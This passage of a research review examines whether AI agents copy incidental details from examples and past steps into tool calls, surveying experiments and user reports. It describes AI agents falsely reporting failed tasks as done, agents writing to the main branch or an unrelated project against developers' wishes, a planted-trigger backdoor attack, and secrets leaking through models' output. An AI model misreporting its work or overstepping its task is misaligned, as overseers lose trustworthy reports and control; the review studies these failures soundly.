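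GPT-4 did almost exactly that for the verb feature when the demonstrations linked it to "does not follow". Its accuracy was 51%, with a gap of 98 percentage points between the two kinds of pair. Without any demonstrations, though, its accuracy was already only 58%, with a gap of 84 points.

Other features did not lower scores. On sentences with an added prepositional phrase, such as "The managers next to the professors performed", GPT-4 scored 96% without demonstrations and 100% with the same kind of one-sided examples. GPT-3.5 improved on the verb feature, from 59% to 78%. *DecodingTrust* concludes that some of these demonstrations help a model find the features that matter. They may also have offset an existing bias, since the gap for GPT-3.5 shrank from 81 to 30 points. Overall, GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead than GPT-4.

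GPT-4 was more susceptible in a related experiment with planted triggers. The researchers took 16 negative film reviews, inserted the nonsense word "cf" into eight of them and labelled those eight positive. GPT-4 then called 89% of new reviews containing "cf" positive, compared with 30% for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 95%. When the researchers instead drew the 16 reviews at random, so that sentiment still explained many of the labels, GPT-4's rate fell to 11%. A change of style had much less effect than the nonsense word. When the researchers rewrote reviews in the style of the Bible, GPT-4's rate was 35%.

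This was a deliberate attack, but it helps explain the results for punctuation. GPT-4 followed an arbitrary string when nothing else in the demonstrations explained the labels, and mostly ignored the same string when sentiment also explained them well. A region code is also an arbitrary string, and the Acme commands contain no competing explanation for it.

*Mind the instructions* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that accidental correlations are a small problem. It compared prompted models of 7 to 65 billion parameters with older, smaller models trained on a specific task. The datasets contained known accidental correlations, and the researchers also tested the models on data designed to be free of them. The task-trained models did much worse on that data. The prompted models' performance dropped far less, and it made little difference whether their examples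 came from the flawed datasets or the cleaner ones.

Weber and colleagues' results probably differ from Si and colleagues' because the two groups chose their examples differently. Weber and colleagues drew theirs at random from datasets in which the correlations are only tendencies, and a handful of random examples may not show a tendency. Si and colleagues made both rules fit every demonstration. A prompt that a developer copies from one afternoon's terminal history is much more like Si and colleagues' prompts. Weber and colleagues also varied the mix of labels in the prompt, sometimes giving every example the same label. They found that the setup of the examples had a small but reliable effect, and that the wording of the question mattered far more.

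### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repetition of Si and colleagues' experiment on a current text model, with or without reasoning. The closest recent work tests other things.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, come closest to testing whether agents copy accidental details, because they planted an accidental pattern in text demonstrations and tested models that reason before answering. Their prompts began with easy multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option. In the real question, the square stood next to an option that could be wrong. The seven kinds of misleading cue they tested, including this one, typically made the three reasoning models switch to the suggested answer in 10% to 30% of cases, while random variation changed 1% to 5% of answers.

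A model's written reasoning sometimes shows how it came to follow the square. Google's Gemini model noticed that its own calculation pointed to a different option, but chose the marked one, writing, "This suggests the user wants me to follow the format of the examples". Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the square's influence in 17% to 35% of the answers that switched because of it. The highest rate for a model without this kind of reasoning was 3%. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for their successors.

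The most recent experiments use models that read both images and text. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five examples could teach a model which object to name in a picture that combined objects, for example one in the foreground and another in the background. The model was asked which option best described the picture. The examples almost never worked. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, normally chose the upper of two objects 69% of the time. After five examples in which the upper object was the answer, it did so only 8% of the time. A direct instruction brought the figure to 100%. The researchers ran these models without reasoning.

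*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that 16 demonstrations helped models describe pictures that contradict what they had learned in training, such as pictures of objects in unusual colours. Letting the models reason first did not consistently help. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) reports that when colour and shape both fit the category in the examples, models generalised differently depending on whether the examples were images or text.

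These results suggest that no single rate describes how susceptible models are to shared details. The same number of examples can dominate a model's output on one task and have no effect on another, even within the same family of models. None of the visual experiments had a model write a value that it could copy from its prompt.

### Hidden values in the context

A value in the context might also influence outputs in ways readers wouldn't notice. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested for this in eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They put a secret number in the context, told the model to keep it private and then made harmless requests. For each model, they trained a second program, called a decoder, to guess the number from the responses.

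They measured the remaining uncertainty in bits. If *qᵢ* is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct digit in position *i*, the measure is

*H* = Σᵢ average(−log₂ *qᵢ*).

A decoder with no information about the secret gives every digit a probability of 1/10 and scores 3.32 bits per digit, or 6.64 bits for a two-digit secret. A decoder that always gives the correct secret a probability of 1 scores 0, so a lower score means more leakage. In the best case for the decoder, the score was 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.06 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 6.62 for GPT-5.4 nano, which showed almost no leakage.

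Nearly all of the leakage of two-digit secrets came from requests for structured numbers, such as a list of 20 random two-digit numbers or a grid of them. Open-ended and conversational requests showed no detectable leakage on any model. Fairoze and colleagues trace the leak to what they call suppression: a model that must protect a number avoids writing it, even when asked for random ones. They calculate suppression as

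1 − *P*(secret) / *P*(chance),

where *P*(secret) is how often the secret appears among the numbers the model writes and *P*(chance) is how often it would appear by chance. A score of 1 means that the secret never appears. Long lists of numbers probably leak more because they give the gap a chance to show. If a model writes 1,000 random two-digit numbers, each value should turn up about ten times, and one that never does is conspicuous. A paragraph with four or five figures leaves out almost every value anyway.

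Conversation can sometimes reveal a secret. In a separate test with real users' prompts and a one-digit secret, a decoder identified Claude Opus 4.6's secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, even after the researchers had removed every digit from the responses. The secret must have affected the wording in some way.

This result with tool arguments does not show that agents carry details from their context into commands, because the models avoided the value they were told to protect instead of repeating it. Fairoze and colleagues also placed other numbers in the context without any instruction to protect them, and the decoder recovered these no better than chance. A region or file path in a demonstration is also an unprotected value, but the numbers in the experiment were not part of worked examples, so the models had no reason to imitate them.

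If a prompt contains a credential, such as an account number, and a firm instruction never to reveal it, the agent could still give some of it away through its choice of other numbers. Wording the instruction more forcefully made this worse for several models. With Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder got 64% of digits right after a long formal policy, but only 5% after "Keep it private".

### From labels to arguments

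The labels in Si and colleagues' prompts are a poor stand-in for the region in the Acme prompt. Each label appeared eight times, and the model had to decide what distinguished the two groups. The Acme prompt has only one region, so an agent can continue the pattern without working out what the region depends on. The agent can also leave the argument out, which the models in these experiments could not do.

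Another contest task in *Inverse Scaling*, Repetitive Algebra, comes closer because its answers are numbers that the model could copy. The prompt gives nine solved equations with the answer 39, then a tenth with the answer 35, then a final question whose correct answer is 39. The score compares the probabilities the model assigns to 39 and 35. Some of the larger models favoured 35, the most recent answer. Others improved with size, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect. This suggests that the last demonstration may influence an agent more than the earlier ones, at least in some models. But the task can't reveal ordinary carry-over, because a model that repeated the most common value would be right.

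The most direct evidence on copied values comes from *DecodingTrust*, although the experiment was designed to test whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised email addresses from an archive of messages at the energy company Enron. The researchers gave the models some people's names and addresses, then a new name, and asked for that person's address. In one condition, all the example addresses had the same domain (the part after the @) as the correct answer.

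When the prompt included five examples with the correct domain, GPT-4 wrote that domain 86% to 99% of the time, depending on the prompt's format. With one such example, it did so 32% to 54% of the time. When the prompt contained only the person's name, GPT-4 wrote the correct domain less than 1% of the time, and five examples with other domains raised that to just over 1%. The domain must therefore have come almost entirely from the examples rather than from memory. It was correct only because the researchers had chosen examples that matched, and the published scores don't show how often GPT-4 copied a wrong domain.

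This closely resembles an agent writing ap-southeast-2 because three commands did. The important difference is that GPT-4 had no other information. The shared domain is a sensible guess for a stranger's address, even if it is probably wrong, because any other particular domain is even less likely. The agent handling the Birch invoices can check a configuration file or omit the flag, but only experiments with tools can show whether agents do so.

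## What has been seen in agents that call tools?

The evidence comes from one controlled experiment on learning tools from examples, a comparison that a developer made by accident, and a few reports from people whose agents sent a wrong value. No one appears to have published the most direct test, which would change one incidental detail in an agent's examples, such as the region, and check whether the agent's calls change with it.

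These cases differ greatly in how well they isolate the effect of the examples. In the controlled experiment, the researchers chose what to vary and ran every condition on the same tasks. The accidental comparison also has two conditions, but they differ in more than the example. A single report has only one condition, so readers have to judge where the wrong value came from by looking at the value itself. This is difficult because models also make up missing values when they have no examples. *HammerBench* (2024), a test of phone assistants, found that requests with missing arguments easily lead models to make up parameters. A single report is therefore much more convincing when the model would have been very unlikely to produce the wrong value without the example.

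### Learning tools from examples alone

Patel and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to use tools without documentation. They gave it 5, 15, 25 or 35 demonstrations of each function. Each demonstration contained a task, the earlier calls in that task and the call to learn from. The demonstrations came from successful runs by other agents that had used the original documentation. The tests ran on WorkBench, which simulates office software such as email and calendars, on the simulated shop from τ-Bench, and on CRMArena, which simulates a company's customer records.

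The agent saw the demonstrations themselves, documentation that a language model had written from them, or that documentation followed by a list of the example calls. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three trials. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for 5 demonstrations per function and the second is for 35.

| Benchmark | Model | Original documentation | Direct demonstrations | Written documentation | Written documentation and example calls |
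|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | o3-mini | 24 | 42, 40 | 29, 25 | 33, 28 |
| WorkBench | GPT-4o-mini | 17 | 51, 40 | 32, 15 | 40, 30 |
| WorkBench | GPT-4o | 17 | 18, 16 | 15, 15 | 16, 15 |
| τ-Bench | o3-mini | 79 | 48, 0 | 10, 8 | 41, 35 |
| τ-Bench | GPT-4o-mini | 69 | 42, 0 | 35, 21 | 57, 51 |
| τ-Bench | GPT-4o | 86 | 55, 0 | 28, 13 | 58, 40 |
| CRMArena | o3-mini | 72 | 69, 0 | 52, 39 | 60, 10 |
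| CRMArena | GPT-4o-mini | 29 | 12, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 0 |
| CRMArena | GPT-4o | 85 | 66, 0 | 8, 14 | 54, 0 |

In τ-Bench and CRMArena, the direct demonstrations included so much conversation history that the prompt exceeded the models' maximum length, so their scores of zero are not evidence of copying. Patel and colleagues cut the history to the last three messages, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could still handle only 5 demonstrations per function. In WorkBench, where all 35 fitted, the extra demonstrations lowered scores by about one percentage point for o3-mini and two for GPT-4o, but by more than ten for GPT-4o-mini.

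The zeros in the last column are harder to interpret because the researchers do not explain them. In CRMArena, GPT-4o fell from 50% with 15 demonstrations to 0% with 25. Such a sudden drop seems more likely to come from an overfull prompt than from a habit that grows with each example.

WorkBench provides the best evidence that agents pick up habits. Its functions take the two optional time arguments that models came to describe as mandatory. Documentation written from more demonstrations also more often included an instruction to add a time zone to them, although the functions reject time zones. Agents that followed this instruction got an error. Agents whose documentation correctly listed the arguments as optional could avoid the error by leaving them out, so the mistaken belief that they were mandatory led directly to failed calls.

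Patel and colleagues do not report how often the mistake occurred, and the scores only partly support their suspicion that repetition caused it. With written documentation, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on WorkBench fell by more than half as the number of demonstrations rose, but GPT-4o's barely changed. Adding demonstrations also changes other things, including the length of the text and the variety of tasks in it. A better experiment would always use 15 demonstrations and vary only how many of them fill in the time arguments.

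The evidence on repeated calls has the same weakness. Patel and colleagues suggest that in WorkBench and CRMArena, the list of example calls taught agents to keep calling the same function. This is plausible, since 35 calls to one function with nothing in between look like the log of an agent that made 35 calls in a row. But the experiment had no condition that broke up the list, and an agent's own earlier calls can also cause it to start repeating itself.

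Direct demonstrations did surprisingly well in WorkBench, more than doubling GPT-4o-mini's score compared with the original documentation. Patel and colleagues warn that this may be because the test tasks closely resembled the demonstrated ones. Many of the tasks share a format, such as sending an email or cancelling an order, and copying works well on such tasks. If Acme's developer tested the agent only on further requests from the Sydney office, the agent would pass every test even if it was copying the region from its examples.

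The demonstrations also contained mistakes, because the researchers kept every call from a run that ended correctly. If the agent sent a message to a non-existent address and then corrected itself, the call with the wrong address still went into the pool as an expert demonstration.

Other researchers have found that more examples can make results worse. According to *ParaTool* (2026), the accuracy of tool calls rises and then falls as developers add usage examples to the prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Semantic Parsing for Conversational Question Answering* (2024) tested how well models turn questions into database queries. Examples nearly doubled the errors of a model that had already received extra training for this task. Its share of queries with invalid syntax rose from 1% to 10%, although examples helped most of the other models write valid queries. Neither result shows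 what went wrong in individual calls or queries, so copied details are only one possible cause.

### A convention that got lost

Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a detail that they should copy. In τ-Bench, order numbers must start with "#", and half of the shop's 14 functions take an order number. None of the documentation that models wrote from the demonstrations mentioned the "#".

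In a second experiment, with o3-mini and 5 demonstrations per function, agents that had only this written documentation completed 9% of the shop tasks. Adding the example calls to the documentation raised the figure to 41%, and agents that saw the demonstrations directly reached 47%. Agents with the original documentation reached 78%. The "#" probably explains much of the gap, because agents that saw real calls could copy the symbol without knowing that it mattered, while agents that read only a summary without it could not.

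Letting the agents practise did not solve the problem, because the guidelines drawn from the practice runs sometimes included advice to remove the "#". In one set, the stated reason was that calls typically left out such "extraneous symbols". After Patel and colleagues added the rule to the guidelines, the agents scored 49%, about the same as agents that could copy the "#" from the demonstrations.

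Replacing the three Acme commands with a written summary might remove the Sydney region in the same way, but it might also remove a prefix that the security team requires.

### One example address

The accidental comparison, which concerns a strategy rather than a value, comes from a developer's blog post, wshoffner.dev's *I Put One Example in a Prompt*. The developer was testing whether AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents, makes them cheaper to run. In one condition, the agent could read the code only by fetching addresses from a web server. The developer explained in the prompt that an address ending in a slash returns a list of the directory's contents, and gave one ending in `/src/` as an example.

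Over ten runs, the server logged 70 requests, 39 for directory listings and 31 for code files. The agent never opened a document, not even AGENTS.md or the project's README. In the other condition, the same agent had ordinary file tools for the same code and task. Its first command listed the files and tried to open AGENTS.md, without knowing whether the file existed.

The developer concludes that the example determined how the agent explored the code. But the post acknowledges that the two conditions also differed in their tools. An agent with file tools can list a directory and try to open a document in a single command, while a fetch retrieves only one address at a time. The evidence is also uneven, with ten logged runs for one condition and a description of one opening command for the other.

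Even if the example caused the behavior, it may have done so in a simpler way than the developer thinks. Files such as AGENTS.md usually sit at the top level of a project, outside `/src/`. An agent that started in `/src/` might never have seen their names, so it would have left them unread even if it hadn't learned a general preference for browsing. Rerunning the agent with the same tools but a top-level path as the example could distinguish between these explanations.

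The agent's answers were correct in every run. The developer noticed the pattern only because the server was logging requests for another reason. Without those logs, the developer would have concluded that agents ignore documentation when they read code remotely.

### Reports of copied values

The most convincing single report, ATheorell's *potential fix for some/dir/ bug #928* (2024), explains why an open-source coding tool occasionally added `some/dir/` to file names. The tool's prompt used that string as a placeholder to show that a file name should include its directory, and the model sometimes took it literally. A model is very unlikely to choose a directory called `some/dir/` on its own, so the string almost certainly came from the prompt. ATheorell first added a note that it was only a placeholder, then removed the placeholder after another contributor suggested leaving it out. However,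 the string was not a complete worked example, and ATheorell expected the change to fix the bug "at least partially".

The best example of an agent copying a date comes from *Few shot examples in the system prompt are being treated as facts*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A developer built a calendar assistant with a function that returns the current date and time. The prompt included a sample conversation in which this function returned a date in September 2020. When a user asked about the evening, the assistant looked up the evening of that 2020 date without calling the function.

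As a workaround, the developer wrote the date in the prompt in a different format and made the calendar function reject that format. The assistant still sent the date from the prompt, received an error, called the function for the current date and tried again. This makes it hard to attribute the wrong date to the model's training. It also shows that the assistant could find the right date but did so only after the function rejected the wrong one. The developer posted a similar prompt because the original contained confidential data, so nobody else could check the exact case.

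Copying the date was less arbitrary than copying a region, because the date in the sample conversation was the result of a call for the current time. The model may have treated it as a real result from earlier in the same session.

Something similar may have happened on Discourse, a platform for online forums. In the thread *AI triage examples not sent properly?*, a user describes an agent that was supposed to flag posts containing bank transfer details. The user gave it one example, which paired a post containing a bank's name, a routing number and an account number with the response "flag". The agent then flagged every post, although none contained such details. When the user asked it to explain its decisions, it cited the bank and the account number from the example. The problem continued even when the agent had a proper flagging tool.

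A reply in the thread points out that Discourse sends examples to the model as earlier turns of the conversation, and that these examples lacked the tool call they should have shown. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, may therefore have read the example as part of the post it had to judge. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to always flag posts, because the only example had the answer "flag". The agent's explanation supports the first account, but a model's stated reason need not be the real cause, and nobody in the thread reports a run without the example. The account number also appeared only in an explanation, and the agent did not send money to an account from its prompt.

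A single tool call can mix copied and invented values. In *VAPI assuming function parameter values* (May 2025), a customer of Vapi, a platform for voice agents, describes an agent that takes messages from hospitals. Instead of asking for the caller's name, the hospital and the message, the agent sent the sample message from its prompt, a request to talk to the on-call doctor, along with a caller name and a hospital that the customer says it made up. It did this despite instructions never to assume values or pass on example values. The request is so ordinary that the model could have produced it without the example, so the customer's account is the only evidence of copying. Vapi's support staff suggested a larger model and less randomness in its output, but the customer did not report whether that helped.

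Place names are even harder to trace. Another user in the OpenAI thread often got "San Francisco, CA" as the location when using OpenAI's sample weather function with a question that named no city. That is the standard sample value in descriptions of such functions, but a model might also choose the city by default.

No one seems to have published a comparable case in which an agent copied a cloud region, a login profile, a password or key, or the name of a person or a storage bucket. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such copying is rare. The path and the date in the cases above were obviously wrong, but a copied region produces a valid command that nobody has a reason to report. Companies are also unlikely to publicly post prompts that contain credentials.

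Extra arguments in tool calls can also have causes other than copying. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added made-up fields to calls to a file-editing tool, while older Claude models did not. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 did this about 20% of the time. The invented names varied widely, which suggests that the model was not copying them from an example. Ronacher suspects that the newer models learned to do this during training with Anthropic's own coding tool, which silently ignores unknown fields. But the errors did not occur in short, fresh prompts, so something in the longer sessions also contributed.

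### Older studies of queries and slots

Before agents became common, researchers studied two tasks similar to tool calling. In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question into a database query. In slot filling, a system extracts values, such as a hotel's price range, from a conversation. Each value fills a slot, which is much like an argument in a tool call.

*In-Context Learning for Few-Shot Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) describes an error much like the habit of filling certain arguments. The system searched a collection for examples similar to the current conversation and put them in the prompt. In one failure, the example filled only the slot for a tourist attraction's name. The model did the same and missed the hotel price range the user had asked for. The researchers call this mimicking the example. They inspected individual errors but did not rerun the conversation with a different example,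 so this evidence is also closer to a single report than to an experiment.

*Data Augmentation for Copy-Mechanism in Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) isolated the effect of slot values by replacing those in a dataset with random strings and leaving the surrounding sentences unchanged. Models did well when the training and test data used the same set of values, and poorly when one used the original values and the other the random strings. They had memorised the values instead of working them out from the sentences. These models learned from their examples by changing their weights, so the result does not show that a model copies values from its prompt, but the method is a good template for testing agents.

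Work on text-to-SQL offers even less direct evidence. *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method that hides table names, column names and values when searching for questions similar to the user's, so that it finds questions with the same structure, whatever their subject. This shows that researchers considered such details a distraction when choosing examples, but not that models copied them into queries.

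### What a wrong argument can do

The harm depends on which argument is wrong. A wrong region can put data under the wrong country's laws, as with the Birch invoices. The error can be harder to spot if the agent writes a program instead of running a command. The program sends requests to each AWS service through a separate object called a client, and AWS explains that a region set on a client overrides the global setting for that client. If an agent copies Sydney into the storage client, the invoices go to Sydney while the rest of the program keeps using Frankfurt. A developer who checks only the global setting will see the correct region and could miss the error.

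Some tools also require the agent to name a region. docs.rs' *use aws.rs*, the source code of a tool that lets agents call AWS services, makes the region a mandatory argument and gives two American regions as examples in its description. An agent using this tool can't avoid the error by omitting the region, so it has to look up the right one or guess.

A wrong region can mislead people even when the agent stores nothing. If an agent asks for a list of Birch's virtual machines in Sydney but the machines are all in Frankfurt, the list comes back empty. The agent might then report that Birch has no machines.

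The main danger of a wrong path is data loss. *Write Tool* (2025), a copy of a tool description for the coding agent Cline, states that the tool overwrites any existing file at the given path and otherwise creates a new one, so a wrong path can destroy a file or leave a stray one. In *Bug Report*, a user on Google's developer forum reports that the coding agent Antigravity wrote and overwrote files in an unrelated project's directory. The user does not attribute this to copied examples, but the report shows the kind of damage that a copied path could do.

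An agent can also put its work in the wrong place without destroying anything. In *Suggestion*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes an agent that mistakenly began, on its own, to use a shortened path for a file. Its edits went to that path, the tests still ran on the unchanged original, and the agent tried the same fix repeatedly.

A copied login profile can give the agent more rights than the task needs. In the tool from docs.rs, the profile is optional, and without one the tool uses the machine's default credentials. If an agent fills in `deploy-admin` because it appeared in the examples, it overrides default credentials that may have had narrow permissions. The command for the Birch bucket would then succeed even if the colleague had no right to create buckets, and the logs would attribute it to the administrator's account. The extra rights also make other mistakes worse, because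 a command with the wrong path or region may run when a permission error would have stopped it.

Copied account numbers and message texts can affect people outside the company. A payment to a sample account may be hard to recover, and in the Vapi case a doctor could have received a message that no caller had left. On Discourse, the only result was a queue of harmless posts for moderators to review. A wrong date can make an assistant report the wrong appointments or add an event to a day that has already passed.

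Copied names can collide with existing ones. Suppose the Acme agent uploads Birch's `june.csv` and copies the destination `s3://acme-prod-reports/` from the first demonstration. Unless the bucket keeps old versions, the upload replaces Acme's own June report. A tool that refuses duplicate names prevents the overwrite, but the agent still has to respond sensibly to the refusal. The developer at wshoffner.dev told an agent to start by creating a new branch, a separate line of work in a code repository. A branch with that name already existed, so the command failed. The agent carried on and saved its changes to the main branch, which the developer did not want.

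## What happens when an agent's own past actions become its examples?

Acme's developer chose the three demonstrations and could have chosen better ones. An agent also produces examples as it works, and no developer selects those. On a long task, its earlier steps stay in the context while it decides on the next one. Some systems also save past runs and put the ones most similar to a new task into the prompt. In both cases the examples tend to resemble each other. Consecutive steps usually involve the same files and accounts, and the system picks saved runs for their similarity to the new task. These examples are therefore more likely to share accidental details than examples that someone made up independently.

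### Earlier steps in a long task

In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) describes this problem at Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent. A typical Manus task takes about 50 tool calls. When the agent helped review a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because its context was full of them. Manus responded by adding small variations to the recorded actions and results, such as different templates, other wording, and minor changes in order or format. Ji gives no measurements, so we don't know how often the agent repeated itself or how much the variations helped.

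Changing the format of an agent's past actions doesn't change a value they all share. If an agent has created 19 buckets in Sydney, writing half of the commands in a different template still leaves `ap-southeast-2` in all 19. The region may even look more deliberate when everything around it varies.

Some controlled evidence suggests that long histories encourage imitation. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in eight simulated environments, including mazes, household chores and online shopping. The agents kept either their full history or a history that grew to 12 steps and was then cut to the latest one. Cutting the history raised the average score from 54 to 69 for Qwen3-8B, from 48 to 59 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 65 to 71 for GPT-4o-mini. As a model wrote each part of a new response, its attention to the same position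 in its earlier responses was unusually high, which is what one would expect if it were copying them. But GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history on the household and shopping tasks, so the old steps also contained useful information.

Cutting the history can cause repetition too. In *DeLoop* (2026), Qwen3-8B got into loops on 29% of 300 tasks when it had its full history. The rate rose to 50–57% when summaries replaced older steps, and to 65% when the system cut off part of the history. An agent that can't see what it has already tried may try it again, so a repeated action is not proof of imitation.

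*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of earlier mistakes by editing a model's history. The model had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. The more wrong totals the researchers put into its earlier answers, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely did not.

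Reasoning may help less in longer, messier tasks. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of reasoning models, describes an agent playing Pokémon that tended to repeat its earlier actions once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. Google calls this observation anecdotal.

Ji recommends leaving failed actions in the context because the agent can learn from the error message. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Sinha and colleagues' result, since their edited histories didn't mark the wrong totals as errors. The Sydney bucket wouldn't produce an error message either.

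### Repeating a call after the tool has changed

These studies measure scores, loops and sums, but Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the arguments of tool calls directly in *Experience Rot*. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the field for participants was called `attendees` in one version of the calendar and `guests` in the other. An agent completed one task and then a similar one, either on the same version or on the other. The services accepted outdated calls without an error, so an agent that wrote `attendees` in the `guests` version created an event with no participants.

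The table shows how often six models completed the second task, compared with agents that had no earlier task.

| Where the current rule appeared | No earlier task | Earlier task, same version | Earlier task, other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tool definition, which listed the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| In the documentation, which explained what a number now meant | 88% | 100% | 42% |
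| In the documentation, which listed the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Nowhere (the documentation gave only a number's range) | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Experience from an earlier task helped agents until the tool changed, after which they did worse than agents with no experience. Agents often wrote `attendees` even though the tool definition they could see used `guests`. Those that had done an earlier task searched the documentation before their first write in at most 6% of runs. When the documentation was complete, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting that the task was done.

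The agents failed more often as they gained experience on the other version. They succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. Agents whose experience was still valid succeeded at least 97% of the time, so a longer conversation can't explain the drop.

The field name was a convention when the agent first used it, so reusing it is not quite copying an accidental detail. But the agents also copied the format of the start time, which the task left open. When only the documentation described the fields, agents with an earlier task reused its time format in every run, and agents without one chose that format in 77% of runs. With a more detailed tool definition, nearly all agents chose the same format, with or without an earlier task. The copied format did no harm, but it is the closest controlled parallel to the copied region.

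Agents also copied habits, such as checking their work. In one condition, the researchers wrote the earlier task and included a step that read back the stored result. After seeing this, 84% of agents checked their own result, compared with 30% when the agents had done the earlier task themselves. Success on the changed tool rose from 46% to 88%.

Moving the agents' experience out of the conversation reduced the harm from a changed tool but didn't remove it. Success fell by 53 percentage points when the first task stayed in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when the agents kept their experience in a notes file, retrieved notes or a reusable script.

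### Stored runs as demonstrations

Systems with long-term memory differ in what they keep. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between raw records of runs, corrected versions of those records, and general rules drawn from several runs.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that stored each request together with what they did in response. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networked devices. For each new request, the agent retrieved one to four records of similar past requests to use as examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

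The researchers measured how similar the new request was to the retrieved one, and how similar the two outputs were. For the hospital agent, they compared requests through numerical representations of the text, and outputs with a program that detects plagiarised code. For the driving agent, the similarity of two paths *v*₁ and *v*₂ was

exp(−‖*v*₁ − *v*₂‖²),

which is 1 for identical paths and approaches 0 as they move apart. On all three agents, more similar requests went with more similar outputs. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

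That correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar requests should often get similar answers. The paper's appendix also defines the driving measure as a comparison between the agent's path and the correct path, not the retrieved one, so it would measure accuracy rather than copying.

The comparison with error-free memory is more convincing. The researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same records but replaced the path in each one with the correct path. The agent did better almost immediately, so mistakes in the original records must have been affecting its driving. Without the corrections, its new mistakes also entered the memory and became examples for later runs. The gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions kept growing when the agent stored every run, and also when a language model decided which runs to store. It closed when the agent stored only runs that were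 close to the correct path.

The choice of what to store affected the other agents too. All of them started with 100 to 180 records.

| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| Every run | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| Runs that matched the correct answer | 39% | 51% | 63% |

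Storing everything was no better than storing nothing, and for two agents it was clearly worse. Deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results raised the network agent's score from 63% to 68% with the strict test of correctness, but lowered it from 61% to 53% when a language model judged the results.

An agent at work rarely has the correct answer to check against. The looser filter for the hospital agent, for example, accepted any run that the model itself signaled was finished. A run that created the Birch bucket in Sydney would pass that filter because the command succeeded.

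A filter based on success could even select for silent errors. If the agent copies a profile that doesn't exist, the command fails and the filter keeps the run out of memory, but if it copies the wrong region and the command still works, the filter saves the run.

### From a run to a rule and back

Many systems also have a language model turn past runs into rules. This could remove accidental details, but it could also make them permanent. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error might survive in such a system:

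1. The agent infers a faulty rule from its records.
2. The rule influences a later run.
3. The system saves that run.
4. The agent infers the same faulty rule again from the new record.

Deleting the original rule doesn't break this loop, because the runs that it influenced are still in the memory.

Wang and colleagues designed a memory that keeps runs and their outcomes but no rules. For each task, the agent retrieves similar runs and either uses them as they are or has a model turn them into advice. The advice can describe actions to imitate, an overall strategy, or mistakes to avoid. A selection program chooses among these options according to what worked on similar tasks. After the task, the system discards the advice and saves only the new run.

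The researchers compared this design with other kinds of memory over ten rounds. In each round, the agents attempted 50 training tasks and updated their memories. The researchers then froze the memories and tested the agents on unseen tasks. The benchmarks were ALFWorld (household chores described in text), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). The table shows the percentage of unseen tasks completed after the tenth round.

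| Model and benchmark | No memory | Runs | Rules | Runs and rules | Runs, advice discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
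| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Memory usually helped, but with Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld, storing both runs and rules was worse than having no memory. Two older methods that store rules also scored lower than no memory in some settings. One of them, ExpeL, completed 7.2% of the ALFWorld tasks with Llama-4-Scout, compared with 29.3% without memory.

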